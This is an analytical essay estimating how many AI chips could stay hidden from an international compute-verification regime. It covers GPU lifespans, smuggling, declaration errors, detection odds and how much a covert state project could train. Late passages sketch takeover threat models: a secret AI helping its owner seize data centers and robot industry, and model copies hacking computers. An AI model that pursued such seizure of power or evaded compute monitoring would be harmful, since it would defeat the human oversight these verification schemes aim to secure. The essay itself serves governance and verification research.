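A cluster can have a failure every day for a year and still keep nearly all of its chips. Hoffman and Smith (2026), two Nvidia engineers, warn in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that a failure rate of 0.01 percent guarantees daily trouble at 10,000 GPUs. If that means one failed GPU a day, and none could be repaired, the cluster would lose less than 4 percent of its chips in a year.

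### How long a fixed stock would last

Most AI accelerators are too new for anyone to have watched a large fleet wear out. The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In a cleaned dataset of 19,319 Titan GPUs, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 1,127 whose first failure was a lost connection to the computer and 3,093 whose first failure was an uncorrectable memory error. Together, they are 22 percent of the GPUs.

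Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 95 percent of GPUs on the coolest of Titan's three levels survived for three years. After six years, more than 90 percent were still working in the best positions on that level and more than 60 percent in the worst.

Epoch AI, however, cites an average of 2.9 years between failures for each Titan GPU. The figures may differ because one GPU can fail several times, and because operators replaced some GPUs before they failed. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, based on the Titan figure and one of about nine years from the Llama 3 run. It also tries averages of three and nine years. Nvidia's total computing power grows 2.3 times a year in each case, and the total for early 2025 ranges only from about 3 million to 4 million H100e.

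Failures barely affect that total because most of the chips in it are new. A hidden stock that gets no new chips is much more sensitive to the assumed lifespan:

| Assumption | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% fail each year, at any age | 75% | 62% | 47% |
| Average life of 3 years | 50% | 9% | under 1% |
| Average life of 5 years | 91% | 50% | 2% |
| Average life of 9 years | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 75% |

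The last three rows use Epoch AI's assumption that lifespans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The Titan record makes an average lifespan of three years look too pessimistic, at least for well-cooled chips. A 54-day run is too short to show whether H100s start to wear out in their sixth year. A regime that waited five years should therefore expect at least half of the hidden chips to still work, but nobody has good evidence about how many would still work after eight.

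### Spare parts and software

Hidden chips, like smuggled ones, get no repairs from their maker. That could matter a lot, because *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. At those rates, a cluster that got no repairs at all would lose 22 to 46 percent of its hardware in a year.

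The usual remedy is to keep spares. Cui and colleagues project that a larger system with Delta's reliability would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than the job requires. Technicians could also repair servers with fans, power supplies and circuit boards from dead ones, so the cluster would shrink gradually.

Loss of software support takes longer to matter. In 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100, a 2017 chip, from new versions of CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its GPUs. The old versions still work, and a cluster with no internet connection has little need for security updates.

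New AI code may not work well on old chips, though. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Hoppers need at least 8 bits. A Hopper can still store a model in 4-bit form and calculate with 8-bit numbers, which saves memory but gives only part of the speed gain. A hidden project would need engineers who could adapt new methods this way.

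### When a working chip costs too much to run

According to Princeton CITP, a working chip becomes worthless to a business when its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. The table shows how far today's chips are from that point, using the earlier figures for power and overhead and assuming electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Chip | Power per H100e, with overhead | Electricity to run 10,000 H100e for a year |
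|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.7 kW | $19 million |
| H100 | 1.5 kW | $11 million |
| B200 | 0.9 kW | $7 million |

An H100 uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour and rents for around $2.50, so it is still valuable. But a company with a limited power supply might replace its H100s with B200s, which would do about 60 percent more computing with the same electricity. It would then probably sell the H100s, which would make them harder to trace.

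A government with a secret project doesn't need the chips to make a profit. Getting 10,000 H100e of compute from A100s instead of B200s would add $12 million a year to its electricity bill, which is trivial for a state.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and $10,000 a year on a three-year one, so a longer schedule makes current profits look better. Many large operators use five- or six-year schedules, according to Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*.

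Critics think this is too long. SpaceDaily reports that the investor Michael Burry puts the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) cites a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates who says the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. Goedecke traces a popular version of the claim, "three years at most", to an unnamed Google architect quoted by an anonymous investor on social media.

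Prices in 2026 don't support the more pessimistic forecasts. SpaceDaily quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, warning that chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for about $30,700 on average in 2023, so Luria's forecast would put its price at $3,000 to $4,600 by 2026 or 2027. The estimates for used H100s given earlier run from $19,500 to $30,000. Most of these are asking prices, but Luria's forecast would be right only if buyers were paying less than a quarter of them.

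Demand for old chips has also lasted. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server and that its A100 servers were completely sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). He has a commercial reason to say so, but research use of the A100 also appears steady. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects from counts through June that about 15,300 papers will mention using A100s in 2026, almost the same as in 2025. It also projects that mentions of the H100 and H200 will more than double to about 9,800, while those of the V100 will fall by a third.

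The accounting dispute is about how long a chip will earn money, which is a poor guide to when it will stop working. Depreciation schedules could still affect an inventory, because a company may delete a chip from its asset register once its book value reaches zero. A regime should require owners to keep the entry until they can prove they sold or destroyed the chip.

### A smaller share without fewer chips

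Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the company's total computing power about four years after their introduction. Its estimates also show how misleading a share can be:

| Generation | Date | Share of Nvidia's total | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | early 2020 | 96% | 65,000 H100e |
| Volta (V100) | end of 2024 | 2% | 82,000 H100e |
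| Ampere (mainly A100) | end of 2022 | 87% | 750,000 H100e |
| Ampere (mainly A100) | end of 2024 | 21% | 830,000 H100e |

Both generations became a much smaller part of the total, even though their own computing power grew slightly. It grew because Nvidia kept selling them for a while and few had failed under Epoch AI's assumptions. The A100s have also become less visible. The Ampere figure corresponds to about 2.6 million A100s, but the public clusters that Air Street Press tracks contain only 41,208.

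Frontier developers eventually stop using old chips. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, based on only five designs from the V100 onward. IFP also uses a figure of roughly four years and expects it to fall, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year.

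Leading companies moved to better chips after four years, but the old ones could still train models. IFP calculates that an H200 gives 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as the newer B300. A developer limited to H200s could match a B300 cluster by spending about 50 percent more.

### Better methods on the same chips

While old chips fail and lose market share, better training methods let the remaining ones do more. Multiplying the improvement in methods by the number of chips still working gives the stock's effective power, measured by what the same chips could have achieved with the methods available at the start:

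*effective power = chips at the start × share still working × improvement in methods*

Suppose someone hides 500,000 H100e and 9 percent fail each year. After five years, 62 percent remain, or 312,000. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate cited earlier, they will be 243 times as efficient by then, so the remaining chips will have about 150 times the effective power of the original stock. A training run that would have taken 23 days on all the original chips would take less than four hours on the remaining ones.

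A regime that restricted AI research might slow this down, though nobody knows by how much. The table repeats the example for slower progress.

| Improvement in methods each year | Effective power after five years | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 312,000 H100e | 0.6 times |
| 10% | 500,000 H100e | 1.0 times |
| 20% | 780,000 H100e | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2.4 million H100e | 4.7 times |
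| Threefold | 76 million H100e | 152 times |

Progress of only 10 percent a year is enough to cancel out chip failures, so a hidden stock would become less dangerous with age only if research limits were extremely effective.

The threefold row probably overstates what a hidden project could achieve. Some improvements depend on features that old chips lack, and others may need large experiments that a small project can't run. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret. But even if a hidden project's yearly improvement were a factor of only 1.5 instead of 3, its chips would have almost five times their original effective power after five years.

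### Races, fixed danger levels and halts

The hidden stock's shrinking share of compute gives some protection under Plan A, because a secret project has to keep up with sanctioned companies that are still growing. Suppose those companies start with 40 million H100e and double that each year, while the hidden project has the same 500,000 as before. The hidden stock would fall from 1.25 percent of the sanctioned stock to about 0.04 percent in five years. Better methods wouldn't change this ratio if both sides had them. New production is already large compared with such a stock. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is four times the hidden stock in this example.

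With threefold annual progress and 9 percent annual losses, the hidden project's effective power would still grow about 2.7 times a year. In a little over four years, it could do what all 40 million sanctioned H100e could do at the start. If the sanctioned companies had used those years to build defenses against such models, the delay might be enough. But if a model at that level would be catastrophic in anyone's hands, the hidden project would be dangerous despite its tiny share of the world's computing power.

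If a worldwide halt capped production at replacement level, the world stock would stay at 40 million H100e, and the hidden share would fall only from 1.25 to 0.8 percent in five years. Limiting research would restrict what the hidden chips could do much more than waiting for them to fail. If methods improved by 20 percent a year instead of threefold, the hidden chips would need about 50 years to match what the whole world's stock could do at the start, and few of them would last that long.

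### Chips kept as a reserve

An owner could also keep the chips in storage. The 9 percent failure rate comes from chips that ran almost continuously, and stored chips avoid that heat and strain. Damp can still corrode their contacts, some parts age even without power, and none of the fleet studies above covers storage. If 1 percent failed each year, about 475,000 of the 500,000 H100e would still work after five years.

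If training methods improve quickly, the owner of hidden chips can finish a project sooner by waiting. Suppose a model would take three years to train on the chips if the owner started now. If methods improve threefold in a year, the owner can store the chips for a year, train the model in the next, and finish a year earlier. If methods improve by only 20 percent, training still takes two and a half years after the wait, and the owner finishes six months later.

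A business would rarely leave its chips idle, because at $2.50 an hour it would forgo about $219 million a year in rent on 10,000 H100s. A state might accept the loss, but it would also have to keep a trained staff and test the servers occasionally, because a cluster that nobody has switched on for five years is unlikely to work on the first attempt.

The reserve is a good reason to keep missing chips on the books regardless of their age. Of 1,000 H100s missing for five years, inspectors should expect about 620 to work if the owner had used them continuously and about 950 if they had been in storage. An owner who knew that inspectors wrote off missing chips after five years could wait until then to use them.

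## Estimating how much computing power could stay hidden

Inspectors who leave missing chips in their records still need to estimate how many of those chips somebody could use. This takes a lot of guessing, but if analysts list each guess separately, other people can change the ones they disagree with. The end of 2025 is the best starting date because most published figures stop there. Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then.

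### Where chips could be missing

The table gives a low, middle and high value for each place where chips could be missing, before inspectors search for them.

| Where chips could be missing | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the production total | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Undeclared Chinese production | 20,000 | 170,000 | 540,000 |
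| False scrapping claims | 10,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Undeclared small clusters | 20,000 | 600,000 | 1.7 million |
| Pooled consumer cards | 10,000 | 40,000 | 130,000 |
| Sum | 370,000 | 1.7 million | 6.2 million |
| Sum without double counting | 350,000 | 1.3 million | 5 million |

The high value for the production total is 10 percent, an error that outside analysts could plausibly make. If makers let others inspect their records, the error might fall to 1 percent or even 0.1 percent. Chips missing from the total would never show up as unaccounted for, but the table includes them because someone could hide them.

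The smuggling figures are Epoch AI's 90 percent range and median. For Chinese production, the low value is about 2,000 wafers that a plant falsely records as scrap. The middle value comes from understating yields for a year, as in the earlier example. The high value is the width of ChinaTalk's range, which is how much would be hidden if Beijing declared the bottom of the range and actual production were at the top.

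The scrapping row starts from 500,000 H100e that owners report as dead, and assumes that 2, 10 or 40 percent of the reports are false. The consumer row is 1 percent of the low, middle and high totals for useful gaming cards. The middle case means somebody has put 600,000 cards into racks or networks, which already seems like a lot.

Estimates differ most for small clusters. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Plan A author Daniel Kokotajlo, puts about 99 percent of AI computing power in large data centers that owners could declare. That would leave 200,000 H100e elsewhere, and the low value assumes that owners fail to declare a tenth of it. But the pattern of cluster sizes used earlier puts nearly 3 million H100e in clusters of 16 to 1,000. The middle value assumes that owners fail to declare 20 percent of that, and the high value 60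 percent, based on the estimated range for the share of banned guns that Australians kept. The high value is probably too pessimistic, since chips leave better sales records than guns did.

The same pattern would put another 1.2 million H100e in clusters of 16 or fewer. The table omits these because owners wouldn't have to declare them. The figure extrapolates a long way from much larger machines, but if it is right, the exempt accelerators hold nearly as much computing power as the whole middle estimate.

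Some chips appear in more than one row. A smuggled server may sit in an undeclared small cluster, and a company that sold its chips to a smuggler may claim that it scrapped them. An error in the production total may also be an error in the estimate of Huawei's production. The last row of the table assumes that half of the chips in the Chinese production, false scrapping and small-cluster rows are also counted in other rows.

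Adding six high values together also exaggerates the top of the range, since all six are unlikely to be true at once. If the errors are independent, a standard shortcut is to square each gap between the high and middle values, add the squares and take the square root. That puts the top of the range 2.1 million above the middle estimate, at about 3.4 million instead of 5 million.

### From missing chips to a working cluster

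A thousand owners with 1,000 undeclared H100s each have a million chips among them, but none of them has a large cluster. What one actor could use is:

*hidden compute = unaccounted stock × share one actor controls × share it can run × share that stays secret*

In the middle case, smuggled chips and undeclared Chinese production make up a little over half of the unaccounted stock. If Beijing collected just under half of these chips, it would control about 25 percent of the unaccounted stock. Some of the chips would be dead or too varied to work well together, and running the rest in clusters would take power, cooling and staff. Inspectors or informants would also find some of the clusters.

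| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccounted stock (H100e) | 350,000 | 1.3 million | 5 million |
| Share one actor controls | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Share it can run | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share that stays secret | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Hidden compute (H100e) | 2,000 | 115,000 | 1.8 million |

The three percentages are guesses, and nobody has measured any of them. The middle result is an average over possible outcomes. If all the chips were at one site with a 50 percent chance of discovery, the actor would end up with either 230,000 H100e or none.

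A researcher at MIRI wrote that nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring, but guessed 10,000 to 500,000 H100e. That guess covers all unmonitored chips, whoever has them, so it is more optimistic than the 1.3 million in the table. It is lower partly because it assumes a determined search has already taken place. The researcher also expects the number to fall as the chips burn out.

### Which guess matters most

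Changing one input at a time, while leaving the others at their middle values, shows where better evidence would help.

| Input | Low to high | Hidden compute (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share one actor controls | 5% to 50% | 23,000 to 229,000 | 10 |
| Share that stays secret | 20% to 80% | 46,000 to 183,000 | 4 |
| Error in the production total | 20,000 to 2 million | 99,000 to 272,000 | 2.8 |
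| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 82,000 to 197,000 | 2.4 |
| Undeclared small clusters | 20,000 to 1.7 million | 89,000 to 163,000 | 1.8 |
| Share it can run | 50% to 90% | 82,000 to 147,000 | 1.8 |
| Undeclared Chinese production | 20,000 to 540,000 | 108,000 to 131,000 | 1.2 |

The share of hidden computing power that one actor controls matters most, and counting chips doesn't measure it. That share depends on whether a government can take chips from companies that paid double for them without anyone telling a foreign journalist. American intelligence agencies may know more about whether a government could do this than any auditor.

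The production total is the first input that inspectors could measure, and its estimate is probably the easiest to improve because a few companies have the records. Smuggling is harder to estimate. CNAS (2025) estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 30 percent of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024.

The starting date matters about as much as the actor's share. If the world's stock grew to 200 million H100e and every percentage stayed the same, the middle result would rise from 115,000 to 1.15 million.

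### The AI Futures Project's covert project

The AI Futures Project has modeled a secret Chinese project for its Plan A scenario. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the group estimates the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers the size of small cities, and the governments would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

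In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes a forecast, made with 80 percent confidence, that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. The forecast assumes that both countries are competent, the United States in carrying out Plan A's policies and China in running its diversion. It counts a diversion as successful if the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence of violation", even if US officials strongly suspect one.

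The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, and a Plan A author replied that this figure is before detection. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has roughly 200 million. For the world's stock to reach that level from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, a little slower than chip sales have been growing.

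| Quantity | Share of 200 million | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside the 98.5 percent | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Top of the 80 percent range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Median diversion, before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Secret project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Bottom of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The secret project has a sixth of the 3 million untracked H100e. The rest could include dead chips, bookkeeping errors, chips that belong to private owners or other governments, and chips that Beijing diverted and inspectors then found.

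Alexander describes the 1.5 percent inconsistently, first as a share of all existing chips and later as a share of China's own. If China had a tenth of the 200 million, 1.5 percent of its chips would be only 300,000 H100e.

The scenario's figure of 500,000 H100e looks plausible and may be low. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, about 500,000 of the 660,000 H100e that smugglers had probably brought into China by the end of 2025 would still work at the start of 2029. Beijing could reach that figure without diverting any newer chips, although it would have to gather the old ones from many owners. A state that spent a year preparing would probably prefer newer chips.

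Power is a serious constraint at this size. Including cooling and other overhead, 500,000 H100e need about 750 megawatts if the chips are H100s, or 450 megawatts if they are B200s. Plan A analyzes a worst case in which China builds the site under a hydroelectric dam, where it could draw power from the turbines without a visible new power line.

The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors or spies would very likely detect a project of this size, though it is less sure of that than of its later safeguards. It expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will make it very confident that no secret project exists. The odds of detection also build up over time. If the yearly chance were 11 percent, a ten-year project would have about a 69 percent chance of detection, compared with 11 percent for a one-year project. A smaller stock of chips therefore helps inspectors in two ways, because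 the project can do less and has to stay secret for longer.

Alexander reports that the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a runaway pace. That conclusion depends on how much computing power the secret project has, how fast AI methods improve, and how many of those improvements reach the project. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

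### What a hidden stock could do

At the training efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 500,000 H100e perform 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> useful operations per second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about one and a half times the estimate for GPT-5 cited earlier, would take them 2.3 days.

| Hidden compute | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100e | 6 days | 19 months |
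| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 115,000 H100e | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1.8 million H100e | 9 minutes | 15 hours |

These times assume that all the chips work together efficiently at one site.

Even 2,000 H100e, the low estimate, is enough to exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in a week. A regime that aims to prevent every banned run would therefore fail at any estimate in the range from 2,000 to 1.8 million.

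These training times are compatible with Alexander's estimate of more than a decade, because a training run is only the last step in building a model. A project with 500,000 H100e can train a GPT-5 in less than three days, but developers first run many experiments to find out which methods work, and some of their full-size runs fail. They also use existing models to write practice problems and grade the answers, which can take a great deal of computing. A project that wants to go beyond known models has to do all of this itself or copy the results from somebody else.

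A yearly total is therefore a better measure. Running all year, 500,000 H100e perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. If a tenth of that went to final training runs, the project could train 16 models of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each and have 90 percent left for research. That is a large program by the standards of 2025. But in Plan A, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, so the sanctioned developers have 200 times the secret project's computing power and could do its year of computing in less than two days.

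Hidden chips could also run finished models, which matters because copies of a capable model can do research or hack computers. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each token then takes about 200 billion operations, or two for every parameter. Chips run models less efficiently than they train them, so suppose each H100e performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. It can generate 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies working at 50 tokens a second each. The 500,000 hidden H100e could run 5 million copies. The project could skip training if it stole a model.

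MIRI cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations came from experiments that used less computing power than 16 H100s provide. If that holds up, chip limits alone would block only about a third of new ideas. But researchers also have to test whether an idea still works in a large model. The draft treaty would require developers on monitored chips to report the code for any training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and inspectors would check it against a list of approved methods. A secret project would therefore have to run its large tests on hidden chips, leaving less computing power for its other work.

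MIRI also discusses replacing some of this guesswork with a supervised "shadow" project, in which international authorities would use as many chips as they think a cheat might have and see how far they get. The researcher has mixed feelings about this. It resembles companies hiring hackers to test their own defenses, but it could lead the authorities to build the dangerous system themselves. Choosing the project's size would also be hard, because the high estimate of hidden compute is about 900 times the low one.

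### Trusting the baseline

Critics of Plan A doubt that percentages like 98.5 can resolve much disagreement between rivals. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, rejects the claim that the system would be "trustless", meaning able to work without either side trusting the other. Friedman argues that both sides would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the rules for judging evidence.

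The first declaration matters because every later percentage is calculated from it. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, but governments declare 19 million and inspectors accept that figure. If inspectors track 98.5 percent of the declared total, they account for 18.7 million H100e. They believe 1.5 percent is untracked, but the real share is 6.4 percent, more than four times as much.

Plan A's defenders can answer part of this. Alexander writes that the agreement has to work even if the other side tries as hard as it can to cheat, so it uses chipmakers' records as well as declarations. Those records are a good check on Nvidia chips in China, but a much weaker one on Huawei's chips and on American chips whose makers answer to the US government.

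Friedman also points out that the AI Futures Project's assessment lists many verification systems that don't exist yet, while the scenario reaches near-total accounting in about three years. This objection seems right for the more advanced equipment. But counting servers and comparing invoices doesn't need new technology, and according to the interview summary, the first monitoring hardware would cost only single-digit billions of dollars.

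Politics may be a bigger problem than equipment. In the middle estimate, a hidden cluster holds 115,000 of the 1.3 million missing H100e, or about 9 percent. Washington would be wrong about most of the missing chips if it accused Beijing of hiding them all, but it might miss the cluster if it waited for unambiguous proof. Someone has to decide which gaps are clerical errors, and officials who want to keep the deal will judge the same evidence differently from those who want to leave it.

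MIRI answers that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would not leave the question of hidden computing power open. They would spend billions on better verification and demand more intrusive inspections. As a last resort, they would threaten to destroy a country's AI infrastructure unless it proved that it was complying. Such threats could deter cheating, but they also make false alarms far more dangerous, and an honest government can't prove where a chip went if nobody kept a record.

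According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If it did collapse, the hidden chips might be a smaller worry than the declared ones. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the sanctioned data centers "dry tinder" because a government that quit the deal could quickly use them for banned research. One percent of the 200 million declared H100e is 2 million, four times as many as the secret project has in the scenario.

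### Hidden chips in a race and under a halt

One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little strategic advantage in Plan A but might bring a lot under a long halt. If each is an H100, they would make up about 0.05 percent of the 200 million H100e in the world in Plan A. To illustrate a long halt, the author imagines a world in 2040 that has dismantled its chip industry and is still negotiating how to restart AI. In this scenario, a secret project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

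A reader who favors dismantling the industry replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chipmaking machines probably wouldn't want a secret project, and put the chance that spies would find one at over 70 percent. The reader added that a secret AI would need factories and robots to gain much power, and those would be easy to see in a world without advanced computing. In Plan A, by contrast, the AI could help its owner take over huge data centers and a robot industry that already exist. Another participant argued that fear alone doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because even a government that fears AI gains an advantage from building one slightly stronger than its rival's.

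The Plan A author agreed that neither side of the comparison is obvious. Readers also worried about better methods. One assumed that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and concluded that a method as efficient as the brain could turn every hidden H100e into roughly one human mind. Estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, and nobody knows how to develop such a method. The author replied that knowledge of methods spreads to secret projects but chips don't. Plan A therefore lets the sanctioned companies add chips quickly while holding back research on methods.

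At the 9 percent annual failure rate used earlier, about 39,000 of the 100,000 GPUs would still work after ten years. With methods 10 to 100 times as efficient, they could do as much as 390,000 to 3.9 million GPUs could have done at the start. The reader who wanted to dismantle the industry instead expected most GPUs to break after about five years, which would ruin a project that couldn't buy more.
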